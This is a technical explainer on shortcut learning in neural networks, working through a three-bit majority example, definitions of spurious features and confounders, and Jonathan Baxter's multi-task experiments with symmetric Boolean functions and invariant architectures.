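# How neural networks learn confounding structure in training data instead of the intended rule

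## How a wrong rule can fit every training label

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model relies on a rule that scores well in training but is not the rule its designer intended. It occurs in networks that read X-rays, sort photographs and process text. It also occurs in networks so small that a person can list every possible input, know the right output for each, and see exactly where the learned rule differs from the intended one.

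Supervised training starts with a set of inputs, each paired with its correct output, called the label. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The inner layers compute values from the input, called the network's representation of the input, and pass them to the output layer. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels.

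The target function is the rule from inputs to outputs that the designer wants the model to learn. It has a value for every possible input, but the training data include only some of them. To estimate how the model does on the rest, designers usually split their examples at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Both parts come from the same source, and the held-back part is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good score on such a test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from that source. The guarantee doesn't extend to an out-of-distribution test, where the inputs come from a different source, such as another hospital or camera, or combine features in ways the training data left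 out.

### The majority of three bits

Suppose the input is three bits, x1, x2 and x3, and the target function is their majority, which is 1 if at least two of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the designer trains on six of the eight possible inputs and withholds 011 and 100.

| Input | In training? | Majority (target) | Copy the first bit | x1 and (x2 or x3) | x1 or (x2 and x3) |
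|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | no | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** |
| 100 | no | **0** | **1** | **0** | **1** |
| 101 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule "copy the first bit" gives the correct label on all six training inputs and the wrong label on both withheld inputs. It is a spurious mapping, which is a rule that matches the target function on all or most of the training data but differs from it on other inputs.

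Four functions fit the six examples, because each of the two withheld inputs, 011 and 100, could have either output. The table lists all four. Training longer on the same examples can't separate them, since each already has zero error there. If all four are equally likely to be the target, any learner will get one of the two withheld outputs right on average, whatever it guesses. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely states the theorem as saying that if any function at all could have generated the data, no learning algorithm beats another on average.

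Of the four functions that fit the six labels, only majority is symmetric. A symmetric Boolean function is a yes-or-no function of a string of bits whose output depends only on how many bits are 1, not on where they are. Another example is parity, which equals 1 when the number of 1s is odd and is usually called XOR on two bits. The six labels don't establish that the target is symmetric, but a designer who knows that it is can work out the two missing labels. The string 011 must have the same output as 101 and 110, which is 1, and 100 must have the same output as 001 and 010, which is 0.

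But symmetry is an assumption that has to come from outside the data. If the designer had wanted the model to copy the first bit, the six labels would have been exactly the same, and a learner with symmetry built in would have failed. A learner's inductive bias is everything it assumes beyond its data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that "data cannot replace making assumptions".

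### Majority as a sum of products

There is a standard way to write Boolean functions that makes the difference between these rules easier to measure. Recode each bit so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, and do the same with the output. Then, as O'Donnell (2012) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, the majority of three bits is

(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3) / 2.

The withheld input 011 becomes (+1, −1, −1). Its three values sum to −1 and their product is +1, so the formula gives (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, which encodes an output of 1. For the input 100, the sum is +1 and the product is −1, so the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = +1, which encodes an output of 0.

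Every Boolean function has exactly one expansion of this kind. Each input has a product that equals 1 on that input and 0 on all the others. For 011, the product is (1 + x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3)/8. Multiplying each product by the function's value on its input, adding all eight results, and simplifying gives the expansion. No bit appears squared, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1.

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. Parity on n bits is the product of all n bits, so it has degree n. Majority on three bits has degree 3 because of the term x1x2x3, while "copy the first bit" is x1 and has degree 1. The other two functions in the table also have degree 3, so copying the first bit is the only low-degree rule among the four that fit. Trained networks tend to learn simpler functions among those that fit the data, which is called simplicity bias. If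 low degree is the relevant kind of simplicity, a network trained on these six examples will learn to copy the first bit.

O'Donnell's notes prove that the coefficient of a product equals the average, over all inputs, of that product times the function. Majority agrees with its first bit on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x1 is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. Over the six training inputs alone, the same average is 1, because withholding 011 and 100 removes the only two disagreements, and x1 therefore matches every training label. The expansion is guaranteed to be unique only over the full set of eight inputs. On the six training inputs, x1 and the four-term formula above take identical values.

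### Features, confounders and a formal definition

A core feature is the property of the input that determines the correct label, and a spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. For majority, the core feature is the number of 1s, and the value of the first bit, taken alone, is a spurious feature. The first bit contributes to the count, but a network that uses it in place of the count has learned the wrong rule. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that what counts as spurious depends on what the designer wants. If the task is to classify birds by habitat, the scenery in the photograph is the core feature and the bird's body is the spurious one.

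Confounding is complete when the spurious mapping and the target function agree on every training example, as with the six examples above, and partial when they disagree on a few. Suppose the designer puts 011 back, with its label 1. Copying the first bit now fails on one of the seven examples. Two functions still fit all seven, majority and "x1 or (x2 and x3)". The second copies the first bit except on 011. A model can therefore keep the shortcut, memorise the one exception, fit every training label and still give the wrong output for the input 100.

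Larger models behave similarly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this usually happens in classifiers. The model first uses the spurious feature to fit most of the examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens out, leaving little gradient to push the model towards the core feature. The model then overfits the few examples that the spurious feature gets wrong.

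In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) produced this effect in a linear model. Each input had 300 coordinates. One was the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another was a spurious feature that matched the label 90 percent of the time, multiplied by ten. The other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On new data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10 percent of the time, it got fewer than 40 percent right, which is worse than chance. It had used the spurious feature to fit most of the training set and the noise to fit the hundred or so exceptions. Puli and colleagues trace this to the training method, which favours the smallest weights that still classify every example by a comfortable margin. A coordinate ten times as large gives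 the same margin with a tenth of the weight. A network may therefore rely on a spurious feature even when a perfectly reliable core feature is available.

When confounding is partial, it helps to split the data into a majority group, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and a minority group, where it disagrees. These terms are unrelated to the majority function. In Puli and colleagues' training data, a model that used only the spurious feature would be right on about 90 percent of all examples but wrong on every example in the minority group. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

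"Confounder" has two meanings. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. In Steinmann and colleagues' example, the confounder is a bird's physical characteristics, which influence both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. This is why water in the background correlates with the label "waterbird". Much of the machine-learning literature instead uses the word for a property of the inputs, such as the background, that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the target function. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this second use, but it persists. For example, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) defines a "confounded shortcut dependency" as reliance on a variable whose association with the label comes from how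 researchers put the training set together. "Confounder" has the machine-learning sense from here on.

The three-bit example has no common cause. The first bit matches the label on six of the eight possible inputs because it helps determine the label. It matches on all six training inputs because the designer left out the two where it doesn't. Steinmann and colleagues would call the first correlation world-induced and the extra correlation from the omission sampling-induced.

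Puli and colleagues also supply a formal definition that suits this case. In it, x is the input, y is the label, z is the spurious feature and s(x) is the core feature. The training and deployment distributions belong to one family of probability distributions over inputs and labels. In every member of the family, the label is the same fixed function of the core feature, y = d(s(x)), but the relation between z and y varies between members. Shortcut learning occurs when a model trained on one member bases its predictions on z. For majority, s(x) is the number of 1s, d returns 1 if that number is at least two and 0 otherwise, and z is the first bit. The probability that z equals y is 1 if inputs are drawn uniformly from the six training strings, 3/4 if they are drawn uniformly from all eight, and 0 if they are drawn from the two withheld strings.

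Not every published definition of a spurious feature covers the case where the intended rule also fits every training label. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call a feature spurious when it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none during deployment. If the core feature fully determines the label in training, no other feature can add information, so none counts as spurious. Their definition fits tasks where the core feature only partly determines the label. D'Amour and colleagues mention one such task, diagnosing skin lesions from photographs, where a doctor's ink marks may record knowledge that isn't in the picture.

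### What a test set can catch

Shortcut learning, as just defined, and ordinary overfitting both produce wrong outputs on new inputs. In overfitting, a model memorises noise specific to its training examples. Networks have ample capacity to do this. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, cite the finding that large image networks can fit entirely random labels with zero error. An i.i.d. test exposes overfitting because that noise doesn't recur in a new sample.

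A test set from the same source as the training data can't expose a shortcut under complete confounding. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with images of stars and moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned to tell them apart and did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify objects by location instead of shape. At least three rules solve the original task, by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and all three get the same score on any test set with the original arrangement. A larger test set doesn't help, because if the spurious feature matches the label throughout the source, the wrong rule makes no errors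 on any sample from that source.

The location rule is itself an XOR of top-or-bottom with left-or-right, so neither coordinate alone predicts the label, and the shortcut was not simple in every sense. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because its design makes it treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. Using such a network is the same kind of remedy as assuming symmetry in the three-bit case.

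D'Amour and colleagues found that the ambiguity is common in practice. They retrained working image, medical-record and language systems with changes as arbitrary as a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. The retrained models scored alike on i.i.d. tests but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified because it can produce many models that score alike on its own test, and which one it produces depends partly on chance.

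A model can also give the right outputs but compute them from the wrong internal structure, which even an out-of-distribution test can miss. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. It compares networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output on every input it can receive. One network, found by an open-ended evolutionary search, drew a skull. The researchers then trained another by ordinary gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull. No choice of test inputs could distinguish the two networks, but their internal units looked nothing alike. In the evolved network, different units handled recognisably different aspects of the picture, while in the trained one, a single concept was split across several units that also affected unrelated things. Kumar and colleagues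 suspect that large models have the same problem and that it harms their ability to generalise and keep learning, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and networks that each draw one picture are weak evidence for it.

Sometimes the wrong structure becomes apparent only when the task changes. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. But when they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between slices of the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to assumptions that had not been built into the network. They gave it positions as continuous numbers, added noise during training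 to keep its errors from accumulating, and let it use only the most recent positions. The network then formed representations of Newtonian forces. When it could use a long history of positions, it fitted ellipses instead. Both rules predicted the orbits accurately, and here too the one the network learned depended on an assumption that the orbits alone did not supply.

### The name and its rivals

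This failure was known long before it was called shortcut learning. In "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020), Geirhos and colleagues argued that earlier work on "dataset bias", "learning under covariate shift", "anti-causal learning" and "the Clever Hans effect" described one problem. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. The paper also describes laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart but were smelling the paint.

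*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* sorts decision rules into nested sets. The widest set contains every possible rule, the next contains the rules that fit the training data, and the next contains those that also pass an i.i.d. test. The innermost contains the intended rule, which also works out of distribution. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails out of distribution. For example, there are 256 Boolean functions of three bits. If the training data labels six of the eight possible inputs, four functions fit those labels and pass any test that reuses the same six inputs, but only one of the four is the intended rule. In *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient, three of the paper's authors concluded that location and shape were both valid solutions to their training task, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

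*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a recent survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives a fair picture of current usage. It uses "spurious correlation" as an umbrella term for an association between the label and a non-essential feature of the input. It treats shortcut learning as a model's reliance on such correlations because they are easy to learn, simplicity bias as a reason for that reliance, and group robustness as the aim of keeping accuracy steady across groups. However, its formal definition has the same spurious attribute occurring with more than one class in the training set, so it describes partial confounding. Steinmann and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version on this ground, since a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The three-bit example supports their objection, because its first bit always matches the label in training, and a definition that excluded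 this case would exclude the most severe form of shortcut learning.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the field "terminologically fractured". Li and colleagues count three kinds of definition of shortcut learning, based on failure under changed data, on causation, and on vulnerability to tiny input changes designed to cause errors. Li and colleagues also propose a definition that compares how strongly a model's errors follow one feature rather than another. They prove that whenever a core feature exists and a model is right on some inputs and wrong on others, some shortcut feature exists too. This definition seems too broad, because it would count a network that had merely memorised noise and so remove the distinction between shortcut learning and overfitting.

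## Baxter's experiments with symmetric Boolean functions

In the three-bit example, the missing labels followed only from the designer's assumption that the target function was symmetric. In the mid-1990s Jonathan Baxter, a doctoral student at Flinders University in South Australia, studied whether a network could learn such an assumption by training on many related tasks at once. He tested this with symmetric Boolean functions. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), a short paper written in 1995 and posted online much later, describes the results. His thesis, *Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, 1994), covers the procedure in more detail.

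Baxter's starting idea is that one task rarely contains enough information to determine a good representation. He gives the example of a network that learns only to recognise the handwritten digit 1. Its inner layers could compute a single value, "yes" for images of a 1 and "no" for all others. This solves the task, but an output layer that receives only that value can't tell a 7 from an A. Baxter could test the idea exactly with Boolean functions because he could list every input and every task.

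### The inputs, the tasks and the network

The inputs were ten-bit strings containing between one and four 1s. There are 385 such strings: 10 with one 1, 45 with two, 120 with three and 210 with four. Four outputs, one for each count of 1s, specify a symmetric function on these strings, so there are 2^4 = 16 such functions. Baxter left out the two constant functions and used the other 14 as his tasks. These include "exactly two 1s", with outputs 0, 1, 0, 0 for the four counts, and parity, with outputs 1, 0, 1, 0.

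The network had a shared part, called the representation, and a separate output node for each task. The representation had three nodes. Each took a weighted sum of the ten input bits, added a constant, and passed the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each output node combined the three resulting values in the same way to give its task's answer. The representation had 33 adjustable numbers (ten weights and a constant for each node), and each output node had four.

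For each run, Baxter drew n tasks at random from the 14, with repeats allowed, and then m labelled examples of each task. To make an example, he picked a count from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and placed that many 1s at random positions. He tried n = 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and values of m from 1 to 171 in steps of 10. Gradient descent adjusted all the weights together to lower the squared error averaged over the tasks, so every task influenced the shared representation.

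In the thesis, Baxter says he stopped training when the mean squared error fell below one millionth, or when no output was more than 0.01 away from its label. If the error improved by less than 0.01 percent over five steps, he treated the network as stuck and started again from new random weights. After training, he measured each network's exact error by computing its output on all 385 strings for every task it had learned.

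### What one task left out

The three node values place each string at a point inside a cube. Baxter plotted these points for three networks. The first had learned one task from 131 examples, the second had learned five tasks from 31 examples each, and the third had learned thirteen tasks from 31 examples each.

The single-task network gave the correct output on all 385 strings. It hadn't memorised them all, since 131 random draws contain only about 92 different strings on average. But its representation did not capture the symmetry or distinguish strings with two, three and four 1s. Baxter attributes this merging to the task, which gave those three counts the same output. Since he had excluded the constant functions, the task must have been "exactly one 1" or its opposite, "at least two 1s".

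A network can produce a perfectly symmetric output from a representation that isn't symmetric, because an output node only divides the cube with a plane. To get this task right, the plane must separate the strings with a single 1 from all the others, and each string must be far enough from the plane to bring its output within 0.01 of its label. Two strings with three 1s can be far apart on the same side and both get the correct output. The training error is then already close to zero, so there is almost no gradient to bring them together.

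Each task adds another plane, which restricts where the points can go. With five tasks, strings with different counts were well separated, although the points for each count were still widely spread. Baxter called the representation learned with thirteen tasks perfect. The number of labelled examples can't explain the improvement from one task to five, because the totals were similar (131 and 155). More examples of the single task would have added little, since the network already gave the correct output on every string.

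The thesis also uses a different measure, representation error, which gives a lower number of tasks. Baxter took the representation from each network that had generalised well, kept its weights fixed, trained new output nodes on it for all 14 tasks, and averaged the remaining error over tasks and inputs. By this measure he needed no more than five tasks for a perfect representation. The two findings are compatible because representation error depends on whether planes can divide the points correctly, which they can do even when the points for each count are spread out, as they are in the plots.

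### The chance that a task separates two counts

A short calculation explains why one task was too few and five were nearly enough. A task separates strings with two 1s from strings with three if it gives the two counts different outputs. It can do this in two ways (0 and 1, or 1 and 0), and there are four ways to fill in the outputs for the other two counts, so 8 of the 14 tasks separate them. The same is true of any other pair of counts, so a randomly drawn task fails to separate a given pair with probability 6/14 = 3/7. Baxter drew his tasks independently, so n tasks all fail to separate the pair with probability (3/7)^n.

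There are six pairs of counts, and a representation suited to all 14 tasks has to separate every one of them. The chance that n random tasks do so is

1 − 6(3/7)^n + 11(1/7)^n.

The middle term subtracts the chance of failure for each of the six pairs. The last term corrects for sets of tasks that leave several pairs merged, which the middle term counts more than once.

| Tasks drawn | Chance that a given pair stays merged | Chance that the tasks separate all six pairs |
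|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 91.4% |
| 9 | 0.05% | 99.7% |
| 13 | 0.002% | 99.99% |

The zero in the top row doesn't depend on which task is used. A yes-or-no function sorts the four counts into only two groups, so a single task always leaves at least two pairs of counts merged, and the task in Baxter's single-task run left three.

Baxter's thesis defines the distance between two inputs as the probability that a randomly drawn task gives them different outputs. For symmetric functions, this distance is 4/7 between strings with different numbers of 1s and 0 between strings with the same number. A training set gives only an estimate of this distance, which is the share of its tasks that give the two inputs different outputs. If the only training task is "exactly one 1", the estimated distance is 0 between a string with two 1s and a string with three, and also 0 between two rearrangements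 of the same string. The labels of that task therefore don't distinguish the first pair, whose counts differ, from the second, whose counts match.

### Learning a new task from a frozen representation

The merging did not harm performance on the task the network had learned, but it matters when someone freezes the representation's weights and trains only a new output node for another task. The table below compares two idealised representations, using simplified values for illustration rather than those Baxter's networks produced. In the first, all three nodes test whether the input has at least two 1s, which is enough for the single task. In the second, one node tests for at least two 1s, one for at least three, and one for four.

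| Number of 1s | Nodes after one task | Nodes that count | "Exactly two 1s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

With the single-task representation, a string with two 1s and a string with three produce the same node values. Any output network, however large or well trained, therefore gives both strings the same answer, but "exactly two 1s" requires 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The best it can do is answer 0 for every string with two or more 1s, which is wrong on all 45 strings with exactly two. Those strings make up a quarter of the examples under Baxter's sampling method.

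With the counting representation, the task is easy. The first node's value minus the second's is 1 for strings with exactly two 1s and 0 for all others. For parity, the first minus the second plus the third gives 0, 1, 0, 1 across the four counts, and the output node only has to reverse it. All 14 tasks work this way because the four sets of values are corners of a cube that do not lie in one plane, and a plane can separate any subset of four such points from the rest. Baxter found this arrangement in a representation that his training had produced, with node values that changed by only about 1 percent when he reordered the bits. Two nodes would not have been enough, because four points in a plane can always be divided into two groups that no straight line can separate.

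The probability calculation doesn't account for this geometry. Tasks can separate every pair of counts and still leave a representation that a single output node can't use for some other symmetric functions. Suppose the training tasks were "at least two 1s", "at least three 1s" and "four 1s". A representation that placed the four counts in order along a straight line could work for all these tasks, but no plane could separate the point for two 1s from the other three. The percentages in the earlier table therefore give the chance that the tasks contain the necessary distinctions, but a network may need more tasks to learn a representation that the output node can use.

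The claim that "exactly two 1s" can't be learned holds only if the representation merges the counts exactly. Baxter points out that small differences usually remain in a network with continuous values, and that an output network with large weights can amplify them. In his training runs, he capped the size of these weights at 20. Moving an output from 0.01 to 0.99 requires the weighted sum to change by about 9.2, so with this cap the node values of the two strings must differ by at least 0.46 in total. A smaller difference can still put the two outputs on the correct sides of 0.5, but not as close to their labels as 0.01 and 0.99.

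### The companion experiment on translation invariance

Amplification explains a surprising result in another of Baxter's experiments. *Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, 1995), a conference paper with the same title as his thesis, describes the experiment. In this experiment, the ten bits formed a ring of pixels, and each input was a block of one to four adjacent pixels at any of ten positions, giving 40 inputs. The 14 tasks were the non-constant functions that depend only on the block's length. The network was larger than the one for symmetric functions, with a hidden layer in the representation and another in each output network.

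Here the representation error was very small even after one task. Baxter explains that a good representation must give a block nearly the same values wherever it appears and give blocks of different lengths different values. Learning a single task perfectly requires a representation that is at least roughly independent of position, which he counts as half the problem. The task may not require all four lengths to be distinct, but slight differences between them remain, and a new output network can enlarge these. In one single-task network, the three-pixel and four-pixel blocks were well apart, while the one-pixel and two-pixel blocks nearly coincided but had a small gap between them. In the thesis he gives essentially the same explanation for the "remarkably low" representation error with symmetric functions.

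Representation error is a lenient test, though. For each of the 14 tasks, Baxter trained the new output network on all 40 labelled inputs from 32 random starts and kept the best result. A low error therefore shows that some output network can use the representation, but not that a learner would find that network from a few examples. He notes that representations learned from more tasks made new tasks quicker to learn, even where the representation error did not reflect this. The average also covers 560 combinations of task and input, so an average squared error of 0.01 could come from five or six completely wrong answers. The scale on his plot of the average error stops at 0.012, while the scale for the largest single error goes up to 0.9, which suggests that a few outputs were badly wrong.

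The single-task networks in this experiment had also been trained on almost every input. They needed roughly 100 to 150 examples to generalise well, and 111 random draws from 40 inputs include about 38 different inputs on average. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they had learned to ignore position. The single-task network for symmetric functions is a better test, because about three quarters of its inputs had not appeared in training.

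Baxter used simpler networks to measure more directly how freezing a bad representation affects later learning. The inputs had five values, each +1 or −1, and a hidden "true" representation turned them into three. Every weight was also +1 or −1, so there were only 2^15 = 32,768 possible settings, and a computer could check them all. For each set of training tasks, he found every representation that fitted the data with no errors, froze it, and used it to learn ten new tasks. When the training set had few tasks and few examples, the frozen representations did considerably worse than learning from scratch. With more of both, they did better than learning from scratch and came close to the true representation. The search didn't use gradient descent, so gradient descent can't explain the early failures. Many representations fitted the small training sets equally well, and most of them were wrong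 for the new tasks.

### How many examples and how many tasks

Learning several tasks together has another advantage, which was the main subject of Baxter's theory. Each task needs fewer examples. Baxter proves that the number of examples per task, m, sufficient for good average performance on n tasks is

m = O(a + b/n).

The notation O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of". Here a is the number of examples needed to learn one task when a suitable representation is already known, and b is the additional number needed to find the representation. Tasks learned separately each need a + b examples, but tasks learned together with a shared representation split the b examples among them.

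For neural networks, a grows with W_O, the number of weights in one output network, and b with W_R, the number in the representation. In full, the bound is

m = O((1/ε²) [(W_O + W_R/n) ln(1/ε) + (1/n) ln(1/δ)]),

where ε is the largest acceptable gap between the average error in training and the true average error, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. In the experiment with symmetric functions, W_O was 4 and W_R was 33. The important term, W_O + W_R/n, is therefore 37 for one task, 10.6 for five and about 6.5 for thirteen. The theory predicts that five tasks learned together need roughly 3.5 times fewer examples each than one task alone. The networks that Baxter plotted used 131 examples for one task and 31 per task for five, a ratio of about 4.2. The agreement is only rough, since he varied m in steps of 10, and he describes the experiment as qualitative support.

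Learning n tasks together can cut the number of examples needed per task by almost a factor of n if nearly all the weights are in the shared representation. The saving disappears if nearly all of them are in the output networks, because the tasks then share very little.

A representation that must also work for new tasks needs enough training tasks as well as enough examples. Baxter's bound on the number of tasks is n = O((1/ε²) W_R ln(1/ε)). With W_R = 33 weights and ε = 0.1, this gives about 7,600 tasks if the constant is ignored, but only 14 different tasks existed and five random draws were enough. He attributes the gap to the worst-case assumptions in the proof. In a longer paper, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), he proves a nearly matching lower bound on the number of examples per task for networks with yes-or-no outputs, so the bound on examples can't be improved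 much. He found no such lower bound for the number of tasks. He also cites an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters were enough to classify about 2,600 others, even though the network that computed the features had several hundred thousand weights.

Baxter found that networks trained on few examples of a symmetric function easily reached zero training error but usually generalised badly. As he added examples, training got stuck more often and had to be restarted. The number of restarts peaked just where generalisation became perfect, then fell quickly to zero. In his interpretation, many weight settings fit a small sample, but most of them compute the wrong function. Adding examples that contradict these settings raises their error above zero, but they remain dips in the loss where gradient descent can get stuck. With still more examples, the dips disappear. The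 experiment on translation invariance did not show this pattern, and he had no explanation for the difference.

### A confounder common to every task

Baxter's single-task network matched the target function on all 385 inputs he used, so it had not learned a spurious mapping on them. Its fault was internal, like that of the network that drew a perfect skull from tangled parts. Baxter does not write about shortcuts. He comes closest to the idea in the longer paper, where he warns that features learned from too few tasks would probably capture "idiosyncrasies specific to those tasks" instead of properties that hold across all tasks.

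The perfect scores also cover only part of the ten-bit strings. Of the 1,024 strings, 639 have either no 1s or more than four, and Baxter neither trained nor tested on them. Each of his tasks fixes the outputs for four counts of 1s and leaves the other seven open, so 2^7 = 128 symmetric functions on the full set of strings agree with it. For example, "an odd number of 1s" and "either one or three 1s" have identical outputs on all 385 strings he used, but differ when there are five 1s. If a designer had meant parity, the 385 strings would have completely confounded it with the other rule. The idealised counting nodes would also have led to the wrong rule. They give 1, 1, 1 for both four and five 1s, so the output for five would be "even".

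Training on more tasks would not have helped here, because all 14 tasks used the same restricted set of inputs. The same problem can arise within the range of one to four 1s. Suppose every training string had its 1s packed at the left end, so the only inputs were 1000000000, 1100000000, 1110000000 and 1111000000. A representation could then copy the second, third and fourth bits, which for the four strings are 0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0; and 1, 1, 1. These are the same values the counting nodes have, so suitable output nodes could compute all 14 tasks from them with no training errors. But for the string 0100000000, which has one 1, the copied bits are 1, 0, 0, so every output node would give the same output as for a string with two 1s.

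The argument applies to any confounder that all the tasks share. Let c(x) be the number of 1s in the input x, and let z(x) be another property that equals c(x) on every training input. Each task has the form d(c(x)), where d assigns an output to each count. On the training inputs, d(c(x)) equals d(z(x)) for every d, so a representation that computes z fits all 14 tasks as well as it fits one. In the earlier calculation, the chance of failure shrank as (3/7)^n with the number of tasks n, because each new task had a 4/7 chance of separating two counts. Here no task can separate c from z, because they never differ in the training data, so the chance of failure stays at 1 for every n.

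Baxter's theorems are consistent with this. They guarantee good performance on new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, and in his framework a task includes the distribution of its inputs as well as the rule for its labels. If the source always packs the 1s to the left, the bit-copying representation works for every new task the source can produce, and its representation error is zero. Like an i.i.d. test, the guarantee applies only to the distribution that was sampled, which here is a distribution of tasks instead of examples. It also covers only the average error, and Baxter notes that a good average does not rule out very bad performance on some tasks. If the average error is 0.01, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 0.1.

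Learning from many tasks still requires assumptions, because someone has to choose the set of possible representations. Baxter calls this choice the "hyper-bias". In his thesis, he considers learning it too, by sampling many collections of tasks, but concludes that the same difficulty would return at each higher level without end.

Greater variety in the inputs removes a shared confounder, but a little variety may not be enough. If half the tasks packed the 1s to the left and the other half packed them to the right, a representation could still fit all the training data with three nodes, which test whether there is a 1 in the second or ninth bit, the third or eighth, and the fourth or seventh. It would still treat 0100000000 as a string with two 1s. Baxter avoided the problem by placing the 1s at random, which put strings like this one into the training data. A single example of it, labelled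 for the task "exactly one 1", is enough to contradict both this representation and the earlier one.

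## Giving the network the symmetry in advance

A network whose output can't depend on the order of the bits has to treat 0100000000 the same as 1000000000, so it can't copy particular bits instead of counting the 1s, even if every training string has its 1s packed to the left. Baxter's networks had to learn the symmetry from many tasks, but a designer who already knows that order is irrelevant can supply the symmetry through the architecture, the starting weights or the training data.

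### How many functions the symmetry rules out

A Boolean function assigns one of two outputs to each of the 2^k strings of k bits, so there are 2^(2^k) such functions. The output of a symmetric function depends only on the number of 1s, which ranges from 0 to k, so there are 2^(k+1) symmetric functions. For ten bits, there are 2^1024 functions, a number with 309 digits, and only 2,048 are symmetric.

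A learner restricted to symmetric functions also needs fewer examples, because each label fixes the output for every string with the same number of ones. Eleven examples, one for each count from zero to ten, completely determine a symmetric function on ten bits, while an unrestricted learner needs all 1,024 strings.

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, connect this count to a guarantee about errors. They imagine a learner that picks at random, with equal probability, among all the functions that fit its training data. The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the learner's average error on new data from the same source. It depends on the training error, the number of examples n, and the KL divergence, which here measures how far the data have narrowed the learner's choice. If the training set contains D different strings,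 2^(2^k − D) of the 2^(2^k) functions still fit, and the KL divergence is

log₂(2^(2^k) / 2^(2^k − D)) = D bits.

For a learner restricted to symmetric functions, the same calculation gives the number of distinct counts in the training set, which is at most k + 1.

When the training error is zero, the bound that Lyle and colleagues use can be simplified to

error ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(1/δ))/n),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and one bit of KL counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the training set has 500 examples drawn uniformly from the ten-bit strings, and δ is 0.05.

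| | All Boolean functions | Symmetric functions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions before training | 2^1024 | 2^11 |
| KL divergence | about 396 bits | at most 11 bits |
| Upper bound on the error | 43% | 2.1% |

The unrestricted learner has to guess on the 61 percent of strings it has not seen, so it gets about 31 percent of all strings wrong.

### Architectures that ignore order

One way to enforce the symmetry is to run a network on every rearrangement of the input and average the outputs. In the three-bit example, averaging and then rounding turns the shortcut "copy the first bit" into the majority rule. For the input 011, the shortcut outputs 0, 1 and 1 on the rearrangements 011, 101 and 110. The average is 2/3, which rounds to 1, the correct output. For the input 100, the shortcut outputs 1, 0 and 0 on the rearrangements 100, 010 and 001. The average is 1/3, which rounds to 0, again the correct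 output.

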